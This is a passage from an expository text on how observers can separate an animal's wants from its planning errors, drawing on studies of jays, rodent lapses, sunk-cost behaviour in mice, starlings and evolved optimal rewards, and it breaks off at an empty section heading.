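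Comparisons within one bird are more reliable. If the first jay also chooses bread over cheese 88 per cent of the time, the second ratio is about 2, so the gap between bread and cheese is twice the gap between worm and bread, provided the bird is equally noisy in both choices. We can test this assumption by offering the jay worms and cheese. The ratios should add up to 3, so it should choose worms about 95 per cent of the time. If it doesn't, the noise either varies between choices or does not have the softmax form. Even if the prediction holds, the overall scale is still unknown.

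The jay's choices could fit the formula even if it never made a mistake. Rawat and Rust show that economists derive the formula for a chooser with no noise. Economists assume that each option has some extra appeal, which varies between occasions and is known to the chooser but hidden from the observer. If this extra appeal follows a Gumbel distribution, the choices look exactly like softmax. The maximum-entropy planner from the mouse studies also leads to this formula, because it counts variety in choices as a reward in itself. Rawat and Rust say it is unclear why anyone would care about variety for its own sake.

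Whether a keeper should always provide worms depends on which reading is correct. Suppose bread is worth 0 to the jay, a worm is worth 1 on average, and the temperature is 1. If the jay takes bread by mistake, its own choices bring it 0.73 on average, and a keeper who always provided worms would raise that to 1. If it takes bread on the days when it prefers bread, its choices bring it $\log(e^1 + e^0)$, or about 1.31, on average, and worms every day would reduce that to 1. A jay that likes variety also gets 1.31, with 0.73 from the food and 0.58 from the variety, and worms every day would reduce that to 1 too.

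### Errors on easy trials

Animals in perception experiments make some errors even when the right answer is obvious. Researchers call these errors lapses. They usually attribute them to inattention or clumsiness and model them as a constant error rate. Two studies of rodents explained lapses differently.

Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, trained rats to judge whether a stream of clicks, flashes or both came faster or slower than 12.5 a second, and to go to one of two ports for a reward. The rats lapsed less often when clicks and flashes came together. Flashes that carried no information about the answer did not reduce lapses in the same way, which is evidence against the explanation that the rats lapsed through inattention and the combination was harder to ignore. Pisupati and colleagues proposed that the rats were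 exploring, since a rat that is unsure which port gives more reward for a given signal will sometimes try the one that seems worse.

They tested this by changing the reward at one port only. Suppose a rat errs on 12 per cent of easy trials and the reward at the right port doubles. If the errors come from inattention, the rat must have been guessing on about 24 per cent of trials, half of them correctly by luck. It should now guess the right port more often, whatever the signal. If it always guesses that port, its errors vanish when the right port is correct and rise to 24 per cent when the left port is. Suppose instead that the errors come from exploration, with a reward worth 1 and a temperature of 0.5. The odds of a correct choice on an easy trial are then $e^2$, which gives 12 per cent errors. Doubling the reward at the right port raises the odds to $e^4$ when that port is correct, and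 errors there fall to 2 per cent. When the left port is clearly correct, the errors stay at 12 per cent, because the right port gives no reward on those trials and there is nothing to double.

The rats' lapses changed only for the port whose reward had changed, as the exploration account predicts. Under this account, a rat that goes to the wrong port wants water as much as ever, but gives up a little of it to learn whether the ports still work as it thinks. An observer who took the lapses as a sign of weak interest in water would infer the wrong reward function.

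Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) explained errors differently in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*. Their main data came from 37 mice that turned a wheel to report whether a striped patch was on the left or right of a screen. They fitted a model in which a mouse moves between hidden states, each with its own rule for using the picture, and compared it with the usual model, which has one rule and a constant lapse rate. A model with three states described the mice well. In one state, the mouse relied heavily on the picture. In the other two, it mostly turned the wheel one way and relied on the picture much less. A state typically lasted for tens to hundreds of trials, so errors clustered in long stretches, whereas a constant lapse rate would spread them evenly through the session.

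A temperature estimated from a whole session can be wrong throughout it if the animal's accuracy changes. Suppose a mouse is 95 per cent correct for half of a session and 60 per cent correct for the other half. Its average of 77.5 per cent implies a ratio of reward gap to temperature of 1.24, but the true ratio is 2.94 in the more accurate half and 0.41 in the other.

A mouse that keeps turning the wheel left may have stopped looking, which would be a planning problem. It may also find left turns less tiring and not be thirsty enough to care, in which case the bias would reflect what it wants. A third possibility is that it is exploring for a hundred trials at a time. Changing the reward on one side, as Pisupati and colleagues did, would help to separate these possibilities if the experimenter did it during a biased run.

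### Waiting because one has waited

A sunk cost is money or time that nobody can get back. Economists consider it a mistake to let sunk costs affect a decision, because no decision can change them. Sweis, Abram and colleagues (2018) reported in *Sensitivity to "sunk costs" in mice, rats, and humans* that all three species make this mistake. The study used 32 mice and 10 rats, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

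The rodents did a task called Restaurant Row. *Mice learn to avoid regret* (Sweis, Thomas and Redish, 2018) describes a version in which 31 mice had one hour a day to collect all their food. A mouse ran round a square maze with a feeding site at each corner, serving chocolate, banana, grape or plain pellets. At each site it entered an offer zone, where the pitch of a tone signalled how long it would have to wait, from 1 to 30 seconds. It could move on or step into a wait zone, where the countdown began and the pitch fell as the time ran down. It could also leave the wait zone at any point and get nothing. People did a similar task with short videos in place of pellets and a download bar in place of the tone.

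Mice, rats and people were all more likely to keep waiting if they had already waited longer, even when the remaining wait was the same. For example, a mouse that accepted a 15-second offer and has waited 5 seconds has 10 seconds left, as does a mouse that accepted a 25-second offer and has waited 15. A mouse that considers only what lies ahead should be equally likely to stay in both cases.

The animal may be making an error, because its planner counts time already spent. Or its reward function may include a dislike of abandoning something it has worked for. Ott, Masset and colleagues (2021), in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, argue that the data can be explained without either assumption.

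They object that the visits being compared differ in more than the time already spent. Suppose that on half of its visits a mouse is very keen on banana and never leaves, and that on the other half it is lukewarm and has a 5 per cent chance of leaving in each second, however long it has been there. Among visits with 10 seconds left, 82 per cent of those that have lasted 5 seconds will end with a pellet, compared with 87 per cent of those that have lasted 15 seconds. The figure rises even though the mouse takes no account of the time it has spent, because more of the lukewarm visits have ended by 15 seconds. Keen visits make up 68 per cent of those remaining at that point, compared with 56 per cent at 5 seconds. Medical researchers call this attrition bias. It occurs in trials when patients who are doing badly drop out, which makes the treatment look better than it is.

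The offer zone adds to the effect. A mouse that feels willing to wait 20 seconds will accept an offer of 15 but refuse one of 25, so the mice that accept the longer offer are more willing to wait from the start.

Ott and colleagues built this into a model. The simulated mouse starts each visit willing to wait 18 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. It accepts the offer if its willingness exceeds the delay. After that, its willingness drifts up or down at random each second, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, and it leaves if its willingness falls below the time remaining. The rule doesn't use the time already spent. Over a million simulated visits, the model produced the same pattern as the animals, including an effect that grew with the time spent.

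They call the simulated mouse rational because at every moment it does what it currently values most. The drift could still be a change in its reward function, if its appetite for banana really rises and falls, or a fault in its planner, if its appetite is steady but its brain estimates the value of a pellet badly. The same ambiguity arose with the noisy jay, and explaining the waiting without sunk costs does not resolve it.

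### The reply from Redish's laboratory

A. David Redish, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota whose laboratory developed the task, replied with Abram and other colleagues from several institutions in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (2022). They reran the model and agreed that it produces the pattern, but disagreed about why.

They changed the model so that the simulated mouse accepted every offer. This weakened the link between time spent and initial willingness, but the apparent sunk-cost effect was at least as strong. Across 36 combinations of the two noise settings, the size of the effect was unrelated to how strongly the survivors differed in their initial willingness. They concluded that the effect arises because the model makes leaving harder as time passes, not because of attrition. The threshold for leaving falls by one second every second, and willingness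 can drift away from it without limit. When they removed both features, the effect disappeared.

This shows that selection at the moment of acceptance is not the main cause, but it does not refute the objection. Ott and colleagues also argued that selection continues during the wait, because mice whose willingness drifts downwards leave. Redish and colleagues did not count this later selection, because they measured attrition only by willingness at the start of each visit. Without later selection, drift would make as many mice less willing as more willing. The falling threshold is the time remaining, not the time spent, and in the crucial comparison it is 10 seconds for both mice. By holding the threshold fixed, Redish and colleagues modelled a mouse that ignores the countdown, which no forward-looking animal should do.

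The disagreement is partly about words. Redish and colleagues define sensitivity to sunk costs as commitment that grows with time spent, and by that definition the simulated mouse is sensitive to them. Ott and colleagues use the term to mean that the time spent itself influences the decision, and only this second meaning is relevant to what a mouse wants.

Redish and colleagues' comparison with real animals is stronger. They estimated how noisy each animal's first decision was from how sharply it distinguished good offers from bad ones. With that much noise, the model could not reproduce the behaviour of 208 mice and 46 rats in the wait zone. In the mice, it matched the size of the sunk-cost effect only by badly mispredicting how the chance of staying depends on the time left when the wait begins. So this model, with its steady drift and straight-line threshold, does not describe mice. The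 general argument still holds, because it requires only some fluctuation in willingness, and Ott and colleagues had said that they did not claim to account for every feature of the data.

Redish and colleagues also list findings that they think a simple account must explain, but several of these fit attrition too:

- Time spent hesitating in the offer zone has no effect on persistence. In the model, willingness begins to drift only in the wait zone.
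- The effect appears mainly when the time left exceeds what that animal usually accepts for that flavour. The model shows this as well.
- Rats that could predict each delay showed a weaker effect. They also chose more consistently, which suggests that their willingness fluctuated less.
- People showed no effect when they had to watch a button for changes of colour while they waited, according to the research behind *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay*. A person who isn't following the countdown resembles the simulated mouse with a fixed threshold, whose apparent effect also shrank.

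Whether a keeper should move a waiting mouse on to the next restaurant depends on which reading is right. Suppose the mouse usually refuses to wait more than 8 seconds for grape, but has already waited 15 and has 10 more to go. If it stays because it wrongly counts the time already lost, moving it on helps it. If it hates to abandon an effort, moving it on may hurt it more than the extra wait would. On the attrition account, the mouse is probably unusually keen on grape that day, and moving it on would be a mistake.

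### A test that could separate them

Ott and colleagues proposed changing the offer during the wait. At a random moment, the tone would change to signal a new delay unrelated to the old one. In their simulation, the apparent sunk-cost effect then vanished, but it returned when they made the simulated mouse willing to wait one second longer for every second it had already waited.

The test depends on the mouse valuing the offer afresh when the tone changes, as they acknowledge. If willingness to wait comes from something lasting, such as hunger or a taste for banana, the mice still waiting after 15 seconds will be keener than average whatever the tone does. A cleaner version would shut each mouse in for a random time before making any offer, so that every mouse had spent time waiting and none could drop out. Redish and colleagues might object that the mouse never committed to this wait, and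 in their data time begins to count only after a commitment.

Later work has mostly added to the original comparison. In *Change-of-mind neuroeconomic decision-making is modulated by LINC00473 in medial prefrontal cortex*, Durand-de Cuttoli, Issler and colleagues (2025) tested 40 mice for 45 days. They had used a virus to make some of the mice produce, in the front of the brain, a human RNA molecule linked to depression in women. Mice in every group were more likely to keep waiting the longer they had already waited. The treatment strengthened this effect in females and weakened it in males, but did not change which offers the mice accepted.

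The researchers conclude that treated females store up more value as they wait. But these females also left the wait zone more often and sooner than treated males, which would enlarge the effect by itself. If the lukewarm mouse described earlier has a 10 per cent chance of leaving each second instead of 5, the two figures become 76 and 89 per cent, and the difference grows from 5 points to 13.

The same study reports behaviour that the researchers interpret as regret, in the everyday sense. After accepting an offer they would normally refuse, mice in most groups were more likely to accept another bad offer at the next restaurant. Durand-de Cuttoli and colleagues compared these occasions with ones when mice in the same group had refused a bad first offer, matching the flavours and value of the offers. They could not match for appetite, and a mouse that is briefly hungrier than usual could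 accept two bad offers in a row without regretting either.

### Persistence with levers and joysticks

Other experiments compare persistence with the best possible behaviour, which avoids some of the trouble with attrition. In one, described in *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task*, monkeys used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target, without knowing how long they would have to do this for a reward. Given the durations used, a monkey would save work by giving up if no reward had come after one second, but the monkeys often carried on to the end. They did so less when a visual signal marked a change in the remaining time, so some of their persistence came from uncertainty about how much time was left. The persistence that remained even with the signal could be either a mistake or a liking for finishing.

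Schneider, Ballintyn and colleagues (2021), in *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice*, gave ten thirsty mice two levers. One delivered a small drink after a fixed number of presses, 6 in some sessions and 12 in others. The other delivered a drink two or five times as large, but needed one more press each time. The mice began with the large drink and switched to the small one as the large one required more presses. Their average reward per press was between 83 and 92 per cent of the best achievable, depending on the condition.

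Chance alone can produce scores this high. A simulated mouse that chose between the levers with equal probability would have scored 92 per cent in the condition with the larger drink and 12 presses, where the real mice scored 88. In the condition with the smaller drink and 6 presses, it would have scored only 60 per cent, while the real mice scored 90. An observer who took a high score as proof of good planning would therefore be badly misled in the first condition but roughly right in the second.

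Schneider and colleagues found that sensitivity to sunk costs almost vanished in the second condition, and they conclude that rationality in mice depends on the task. This is possibly because careless choices lost a mouse 40 per cent of its reward in that condition and only 8 per cent in the other, so it had more to gain from being careful. If so, the same mouse with the same thirst will appear biased in one condition and not in the other, and an estimate of its noise in one will not apply to the other.

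### Food met when hungry

Persistence might also arise because an animal's needs grow while it waits. A mouse uses energy in the wait zone, so a pellet is worth slightly more to it at the end of the wait than at the start. Redish and colleagues note that this can't explain why people keep waiting for videos. But the underlying idea, state-dependent valuation, came from experiments on other animals in which hunger had a much larger effect.

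Alex Kacelnik, Lorena Pompilio and colleagues trained starlings with two food sources, one that each bird met when hungry and another that it met after eating. When offered both together, the starlings preferred the source they had met when hungry, whether or not they were hungry during the test. Pompilio and Kacelnik reported in *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice* (2005) that starlings could prefer this source even when its food took longer to arrive. With Spencer Behmer, they found the same preference in desert locusts, in *State-dependent learned valuation drives choice in an invertebrate* (2006).

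A starling would behave this way if it followed a simple rule of thumb and valued each food source by how much good the food did when the bird ate it. Suppose the benefit of food grows with the square root of the bird's reserves, and each source gives 5 units. A hungry starling that goes from 4 units of reserves to 9 gains $\sqrt{9} - \sqrt{4} = 1$, while a well-fed one that goes from 25 to 30 gains only 0.48. The bird will therefore value the source it used when hungry about twice as much as the one it used when well fed. But when it chooses between them in the test, its reserves are the same whichever it picks, so 5 units from either source would do it the same good.

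Whether this preference is an error depends on why the starling values the food. If it wants food for what it adds to its reserves, it is using an out-of-date value, and the error is in its planner. A keeper who gave it the quicker food would be helping. But the starling may have come to like the source that fed it when it was starving. The extra value would then be part of its reward function, and the keeper would be taking away something it wants. There is some evidence that past hardship can affect the value of the reward itself. Stanford University (2026) reports on research that links the effort an animal has spent to how much it values a reward, through dopamine release in the brain. However, a change in valuation could still be a change in what the animal expects, so this evidence does not decide between the two readings.

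Testing the birds both hungry and fed ruled out current hunger as the explanation for their choice. Another experiment could let a starling meet both sources many more times at the same level of hunger. If the preference faded as the bird's memories became more accurate, that would suggest an error that experience corrects. If it lasted, that would be some evidence of a learned liking, though a bird that had stopped updating its memories would behave the same way. Whether the rule serves starlings well in the wild is a separate question about how they evolved.

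### Where new data helped

The most informative experiment on any of these disputes changed the reward on one side and left the other alone. Inattention and the rival explanation for the rats' lapses predicted different errors after this change, and the results counted against inattention. This conclusion still depends on an assumption about wants and one about planning. The first is that a larger reward is worth more to a rat, and the second is that the change did not also alter how well the rat attended to each signal. Few people would reject either. The signal in the joystick task also narrowed the possibilities, by showing that monkeys persist partly because they don't know how long the work will last.

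The dispute over Restaurant Row has moved less, although it has far more data. The comparison is evidence of sunk costs only if a mouse with 10 seconds left is equally keen on the pellet however long it has already waited. Ott and colleagues deny this, and testing hundreds more mice in the same way cannot show who is right, because nobody observes how keen the mice are. Similarly, anyone who says the starlings err has to assume that two equal portions of food are equally good to a bird whatever it remembers about them. A better model of how starlings remember food could predict every choice they make without testing that assumption.

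## Assuming that evolution made animals near-optimal

An observer can't tell from a starling's behaviour alone whether it is making a mistake. Some further assumption is needed, and biologists have usually based it on evolution. Animals that wasted food or chose poor mates left fewer descendants than their rivals, so natural selection should have removed the worst habits over many generations. The strongest version of the assumption is that an animal in its natural habitat does almost exactly what will maximise its *fitness*, roughly the number of descendants it can expect to leave. An observer could then treat the animal as a near-perfect planner and infer its goals from its behaviour.

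### Optimal foraging and its inverse

Optimal foraging theory, which ecologists developed in the 1960s and 1970s, relies on the assumption that evolution made animals near-optimal. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* explains that the theory treats animals as maximisers and often uses the rate of energy gain as a proxy for fitness. An ecologist calculates how an ideal forager would behave, given how long each food takes to find and eat, and compares this with what the animal does. The rule that predicted when Blanchard and Hayden's monkeys would leave a patch of food comes from this kind of calculation.

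The theory specifies both parts of a planner-reward pair by assuming that the animal wants energy and plans perfectly. When an animal doesn't behave as predicted, the ecologist can look for a constraint missing from the calculation, such as the animal's inability to tell two kinds of prey apart. In *A state-free optimization model for sequences of behaviour*, Grafen (2002) notes that biologists who model behaviour usually take the maximised quantity for granted and test whether they understand how the animal maximises it.

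David McFarland and Alasdair Houston reversed this method in 1981, seventeen years before Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. They still assumed that the animal optimises, but used its behaviour to infer its goal function, the quantity it is maximising. Grafen reports that they called this the "inverse optimality approach".

Suppose, as a simplified case, that a jay has food and water side by side and is short of both, by $h$ grams of food and $t$ grams of water. Its discomfort is $h^2 + w t^2$, where $w$ measures how much water matters to it compared with food. A gram of food reduces the discomfort by about $2h$ and a gram of water by about $2wt$, so a perfect planner switches from eating to drinking when $h = wt$. If the jay plans perfectly and switches when it is 10 grams short of food and 5 grams short of water, $w$ must be 2.

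That answer assumes that the shortages are squared. If discomfort is $h^3 + w t^3$ instead, the same switch implies that $w$ is 4. Watching the jay at other levels of hunger wouldn't show which formula is right, because under both it switches whenever its food shortage is twice its water shortage. But under the squared formula the jay is worse off 10 grams short of food than 6.5 grams short of water, while under the cubed formula it is better off.

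Grafen wanted to use the approach for animal welfare. Researchers in that field had borrowed the economic model of a shopper, treating the weight of a door that a mink must push as the price of what lies behind it. Grafen points out that a mink, unlike a shopper with limited money, has no fixed budget of pushes. Half an hour of eating also has no fixed price, since it takes one push in a single session and three in ten-minute bouts. In Grafen's alternative, each activity brings a benefit that depends on how long the animal does it, and another, often negative, that depends on how long it goes without doing it. The model assumes that the animal chooses the repeating sequence of activities that gives it the highest overall rate of benefit. It leaves open which activities matter most, so play could turn out to be as important to a mink as food, even if nobody knows why play evolved.

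### Three meanings of rationality

Alex Kacelnik distinguishes three meanings of "rational". Psychologists and philosophers call a decision rational if the animal reached it by good reasoning. Economists require only that choices be consistent enough to fit a single scale of value. Biologists call behaviour rational if it maximises fitness in the circumstances in which the animal evolved.

Evolution can at most make an animal rational in the biological sense, whereas inverse reinforcement learning assumes something closer to economic rationality. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?*, summarise a chapter by Kacelnik and colleagues as showing that the economists' axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour. They aren't sufficient because an animal can have consistent preferences that harm it. For example, a jay that always preferred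 pebbles to bread and bread to worms would be consistent but would starve.

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, showed that an optimal animal's preferences need not be consistent. An animal that gains food at the highest possible rate can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, this result requires that what is available now indicates what will be available soon, and that the foods take different amounts of time to handle.

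For example, a jay might have ten minutes left before dark. A nut gives it 10 units of energy and takes ten minutes to open. A grub gives 7 and takes five minutes, but burrows out of reach unless the jay grabs it at once. A helping of berries gives 6 and takes five minutes, and there are always more.

| On offer | Best choice now | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nut or grub | Nut | 10 units, against 7 and no time left for the nut |
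| Grub or berries | Grub | Grub then berries gives 13, against 12 for berries twice |
| Nut or berries | Berries | Berries twice gives 12, against 10 |

The jay wants only energy and plans perfectly, but an observer who tried to give each food a fixed value would fail, and might attribute the jay's choices to noise or changing tastes. In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), the economist Herbert Gintis similarly found nothing anomalous in the published result, because the choices look inconsistent only when the modeller leaves out the chance that each option will appear or disappear.

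Gintis is right that a fuller description of the options restores consistency, which helps defend the assumption that animals plan well. Gray jays, honeybees and hummingbirds all let apparently irrelevant options affect their choices, and they may have good reasons. But this defence makes the observer's task harder, because to infer the jay's simple desire for energy, the observer has to know that grubs burrow and berries last, or at least that the jay expects them to. In a laboratory, where an experimenter decides what appears next, the jay may still act on expectations suited to the woods.

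### The best an animal can do with limited computation

Nobody believes that animals can compute the ideal plan in every situation. *Resource rationality* allows for this by assuming that an animal makes the best use of limited computing power. In one version, computation has a cost, and evolution or learning has given the animal the planner $p$ that maximises

$$\text{reward earned by using } p \;-\; \text{cost of running } p$$

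If evolution made animals near-optimal given the resources that computation uses, a rule of thumb can be an animal's best available way to plan, because a more sophisticated method would use more resources than it gained. An observer then no longer needs a separate theory of each bias, but does need to know how much of the animal's resources computation uses, which is as hidden as the biases were.

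Suppose a jay can eat bread worth 1 now or wait four steps for a worm worth $m$, and that looking four steps ahead reduces the total value it gets by $k$. Looking ahead is worthwhile only if $m - k$ is greater than 1. If the jay takes the bread without looking, the observer learns that $k$ is at least $m - 1$. A jay that wants the worm a great deal but finds planning very hard behaves like one that wants it only slightly more than bread and finds planning fairly easy.

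A jay that finds it an effort to plan can also look like one that dislikes waiting. Suppose the worm is worth 3 and the effort of looking ahead subtracts 2.4. This jay takes the bread, and so does a jay that looks ahead without effort but loses 0.6 for every step of waiting. Making both jays wait would help only the first, just as it would help a short-sighted jay.

If the assumption holds, animals should plan more carefully when more is at stake, which researchers can test. The mice in Schneider and colleagues' lever experiment fit this prediction, since they were less sensitive to sunk costs when careless choices had worse consequences. But a rise in accuracy with the stakes shows only that planning has some downside for the animal, not how large that downside is compared with the value of a worm.

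Armstrong and Mindermann considered this approach for humans. They accept that one could in theory explain many biases as the best use of limited computation in some set of ancestral environments, but think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that the approach assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false. The second objection applies to animals too, and better data on computation would not resolve it.

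### Fitness is not the reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, set out exactly how an animal's reward can differ from its fitness. They take an agent with a fixed way of learning and planning, and ask which reward function would bring it the most fitness if it spent its life pursuing that reward:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\left[F(h_r)\right]$$

Here $h_r$ is everything that happens in the life of an agent with reward function $r$, and $F(h_r)$ is the fitness that results. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the environments the agent might live in. The *optimal reward* $r^*$ is the reward function with the highest average fitness. In this model, evolution searches for $r^*$ across generations, while each agent learns within its lifetime how to obtain reward under its own $r$.

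Singh and colleagues simulated an agent on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating raised the agent's fitness, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and the best one penalised thirst itself. A hungry agent received −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't. A perfect planner would have sought water without this penalty, as a means to food, but this agent had to learn by trial and error, and the penalty helped it learn. The penalty had to be about the right size, because agents that were rewarded too much for relieving thirst didn't eat often enough.

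*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a second simulation in which the effect is far larger. A bird lives in a small space with three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at the end. The bird can't see the worm until it gets there. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird's fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

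This bird calculates the best plan at every step, but it uses an inaccurate model of its world. It considers only what it currently senses, so it ignores which corridors it has just checked, and it expects worms where it has found them before. Singh and colleagues gave it a reward for eating, a reward for doing things it hadn't recently done in the same place, or a mixture of the two, and looked for the mixture that made it fittest.

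| Bird's reward function | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.09 |
| No reward, so the bird acts at random | 60.5 |
| Best mixture: weight 0.147 on eating, 0.989 on novelty | 408.7 |

The bird that wants only worms does much worse than the one that wants nothing, because it gets stuck where it imagines a worm to be. The most successful bird cares far more about novelty than about worms. Repeating an action that it last took in the same place ten steps ago earns it a novelty reward of 0.89, about six times what it gets from being fed. Only worms contribute to its fitness, but an observer who inferred from its success that it mainly wanted worms would be wrong about its reward function.

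Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan. They were writing about artificial agents, so a designer's goal takes the place of fitness, but the goal was again to eat worms. This time the bird could see where the worm was, and never needed to look more than eight steps ahead to reach it. With a planning depth of eight or more, no reward did better than one for eating only. With a depth of zero, the bird acted at random whatever its reward. At depths in between, the best reward also favoured novelty, and in some cases this helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

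An animal's reward can therefore be an adaptation to the faults of its planner, which makes it risky to infer the reward and the planner separately. If we assume that the animal wants fitness, we'll blame its planner for every detour it makes out of curiosity. If we assume that it plans well, we may still mistake a desire for novelty for a skilled search for food. Sorg and colleagues also tested a bird that couldn't see distant worms but could remember which corridors it had checked. It ate about 0.115 worms a step, compared with 0.075 for the forgetful bird with the best mixture of rewards. Both found worms far more often than a bird that acted at random. In a bare cage with a bowl of worms, though, the bird with the memory would have everything it wanted, while the forgetful bird would lack most of what it wanted.

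The simulations don't show that real animals have rewards of this kind. Singh and colleagues fixed the planner and searched only for a reward, whereas evolution can also improve an animal's memory or foresight. They also searched only a small family of reward functions, and chose the novelty term because they expected it to help. Other evidence does support such rewards. In experiments they review, hungry rats sometimes explored new places instead of eating, and monkeys pressed bars for a chance to look out of a window. Children begin to explore too soon after birth to have learned that exploring leads to food.

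An observer who knew an animal's limitations might be able to calculate the reward that evolution should have given it. This would improve on assuming that the animal wants fitness, but it would often leave several possible rewards. Selection acts on what animals do, so two birds that behave identically in every situation their ancestors met leave the same number of offspring, whatever each wants, unless one has a brain that uses more energy. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone can't separate wants from planning therefore also limits what selection can separate.

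### Outside the habitat where the animal evolved

Evolved rewards are also likely to lag behind a changing environment. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) argue that evolution slowly aligns an animal's reward function with fitness, but that environmental changes make the two diverge again. Human activity can change a habitat within a single generation, too quickly for selection to respond.

An *ecological trap* is a habitat that animals prefer even though they survive or breed less well there than they would elsewhere. It arises when a cue that used to indicate a good habitat no longer does. Some mayflies, for example, lay their eggs on asphalt roads, which polarise reflected light much as water does, and the eggs dry out. An observer who assumed that the mayfly planned perfectly and had accurate beliefs would have to conclude that it wanted to lay its eggs on a road. It is more plausible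 that the mayfly wants water and mistakes the road for it, or that it wants polarised light. Both accounts predict the same behaviour beside a stream. Laying eggs on the road shows that the mayfly isn't pursuing fitness successfully, but it doesn't show which account is true.

A *supernormal stimulus* is an exaggerated version of a natural cue that animals respond to more strongly than to the real thing. The biologist Niko Tinbergen described oystercatchers that left their own egg and tried to sit on an artificial one several times its size. Before giant artificial eggs existed, a preference for larger eggs did little harm and may have helped birds to favour healthy ones, so selection never had to set an upper limit. The oystercatcher may mistake the giant egg for an excellent one, or it may simply like sitting on large round objects. Both explanations are compatible with millions of years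 of successful nesting.

Laboratories can expose animals to the same sort of mismatch. Houston, McNamara and Steer, in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, point out that several rules may work equally well where they evolved, but some may do very badly in a new environment such as a laboratory. We therefore can't tell from an animal's past success which rule it follows. A research proposal on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, recommends that theorists study how simple mechanisms evolve to perform well in changing and dangerous environments, instead of working out complex optimal behaviour for simple ones.

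In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) had starlings choose between options that gave food with different probabilities after a delay. When the option less likely to give food came with a signal, straight after the choice, that showed whether food was coming, the birds strongly preferred it, and so lost food. They couldn't use the information, because nothing they did after choosing affected the outcome. When the signal came only just before the outcome, the preference disappeared.

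In the wild, such information is usually worth having, because a predator that knows its prey has escaped can stop chasing it. The starlings behaved as if they too could stop early. Suppose a predator takes one second to find prey and ten to chase it. With one kind of prey, it has a 50 per cent chance of success but can't tell the result until the end of the chase. With another, the chance is only 20 per cent, but the predator knows at once whether it will succeed and can give up if it won't. The first kind provides about 2.7 meals a minute and the second 4, but the second would provide only 1.1 if the predator had to finish every chase.

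Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that irrational choices in experiments can support the idea that evolution made animals near-optimal. Their explanation accounts for the effect of timing, since early warning lets an animal avoid more of a chase than late warning does. But a critic could object that almost any mistake can be excused by imagining an ancestral world in which it would have been useful. The ancestral world then becomes another unknown, alongside the reward and the planner, and without independent evidence about it, assuming optimality no longer does most of what it did to narrow down either. Even if this account of the starlings' past is right, what they want now remains uncertain. They may want food and wrongly expect to be able to use the information, or they may have evolved to enjoy finding out.

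Farm animals live in conditions even further from those in which their ancestors evolved. Grafen observes that the quantity an animal maximises in an artificial environment may differ greatly from fitness, especially where farmers control or prevent breeding. Farmers have also changed the animals themselves. They have bred meat chickens for rapid growth, and the parent birds have such large appetites that many farms restrict their feed to prevent obesity. Such a hen's appetite is a poor guide to what would help her leave descendants.

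### Where the assumption is most defensible

Selection can remove a fault in planning only if the fault reduces the average number of offspring enough to outweigh chance. By a rough rule from population genetics, chance dominates when the average proportional loss is well below 1 divided by twice the breeding population. For 1,000 breeding birds, this threshold is 0.05 per cent. A fault that loses a bird 1 per cent of its offspring when the relevant situation arises is well above the threshold if every bird faces that situation. If only one bird in a hundred ever does, the average loss falls to 0.01 per cent, and selection will barely affect the fault. The assumption of near-optimality is therefore most trustworthy for tasks that a species has faced for many generations, that most individuals face, and that greatly affect survival or breeding.

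Choosing a mate is such a task, and *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) offers unusually direct support, because the researchers measured how the choices affected reproduction and didn't have to assume it. Male flies ranked females from different genetic lines in a consistent order, and their preferences enabled them to maximise their number of offspring. These preferences largely persisted when the researchers impaired the flies' sight or their chemical senses.

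For many apparent biases, nobody has made that measurement. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* suggests that choices that look irrational may be adaptive, but leaves open whether such biases operate in the wild and how much they affect fitness. Until someone measures this, evolution gives us little reason to call a capuchin's bias either a mistake or a sensible strategy.

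The assumption is weakest for rare choices, choices with little at stake, and choices that involve objects or surroundings the species has only recently encountered. Most experiments on self-control and most decisions about housing involve at least one of these. Jays have long had to decide when to leave a patch of food, for example, but reading symbols on a drawer is new to them.

Even for the fruit flies, the evidence is more informative about planning than about wants. A male that reliably picks the most fertile female may want a certain smell or shape that went with fertility in his ancestors' world, and not want offspring at all. As long as the smell and shape still go with fertility, we will predict his choice correctly whether we assume he wants offspring, the smell or the shape. The predictions would differ if someone offered him the smell on a piece of cotton.

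## Testing the same animal in several environments

In nature, the smell of a fertile female fly comes with the female herself. A researcher can separate the two by putting the smell on a piece of cotton, then see whether the male still courts. Experimenters can do the same with other animals by changing what an action leads to and watching how the behaviour changes. Two well-chosen environments are enough to recover almost everything about an animal's reward function if the experimenters know how it plans. Otherwise, testing it in more environments will rule out some wrong accounts of how the animal plans, but never all of them.

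### What a second environment adds

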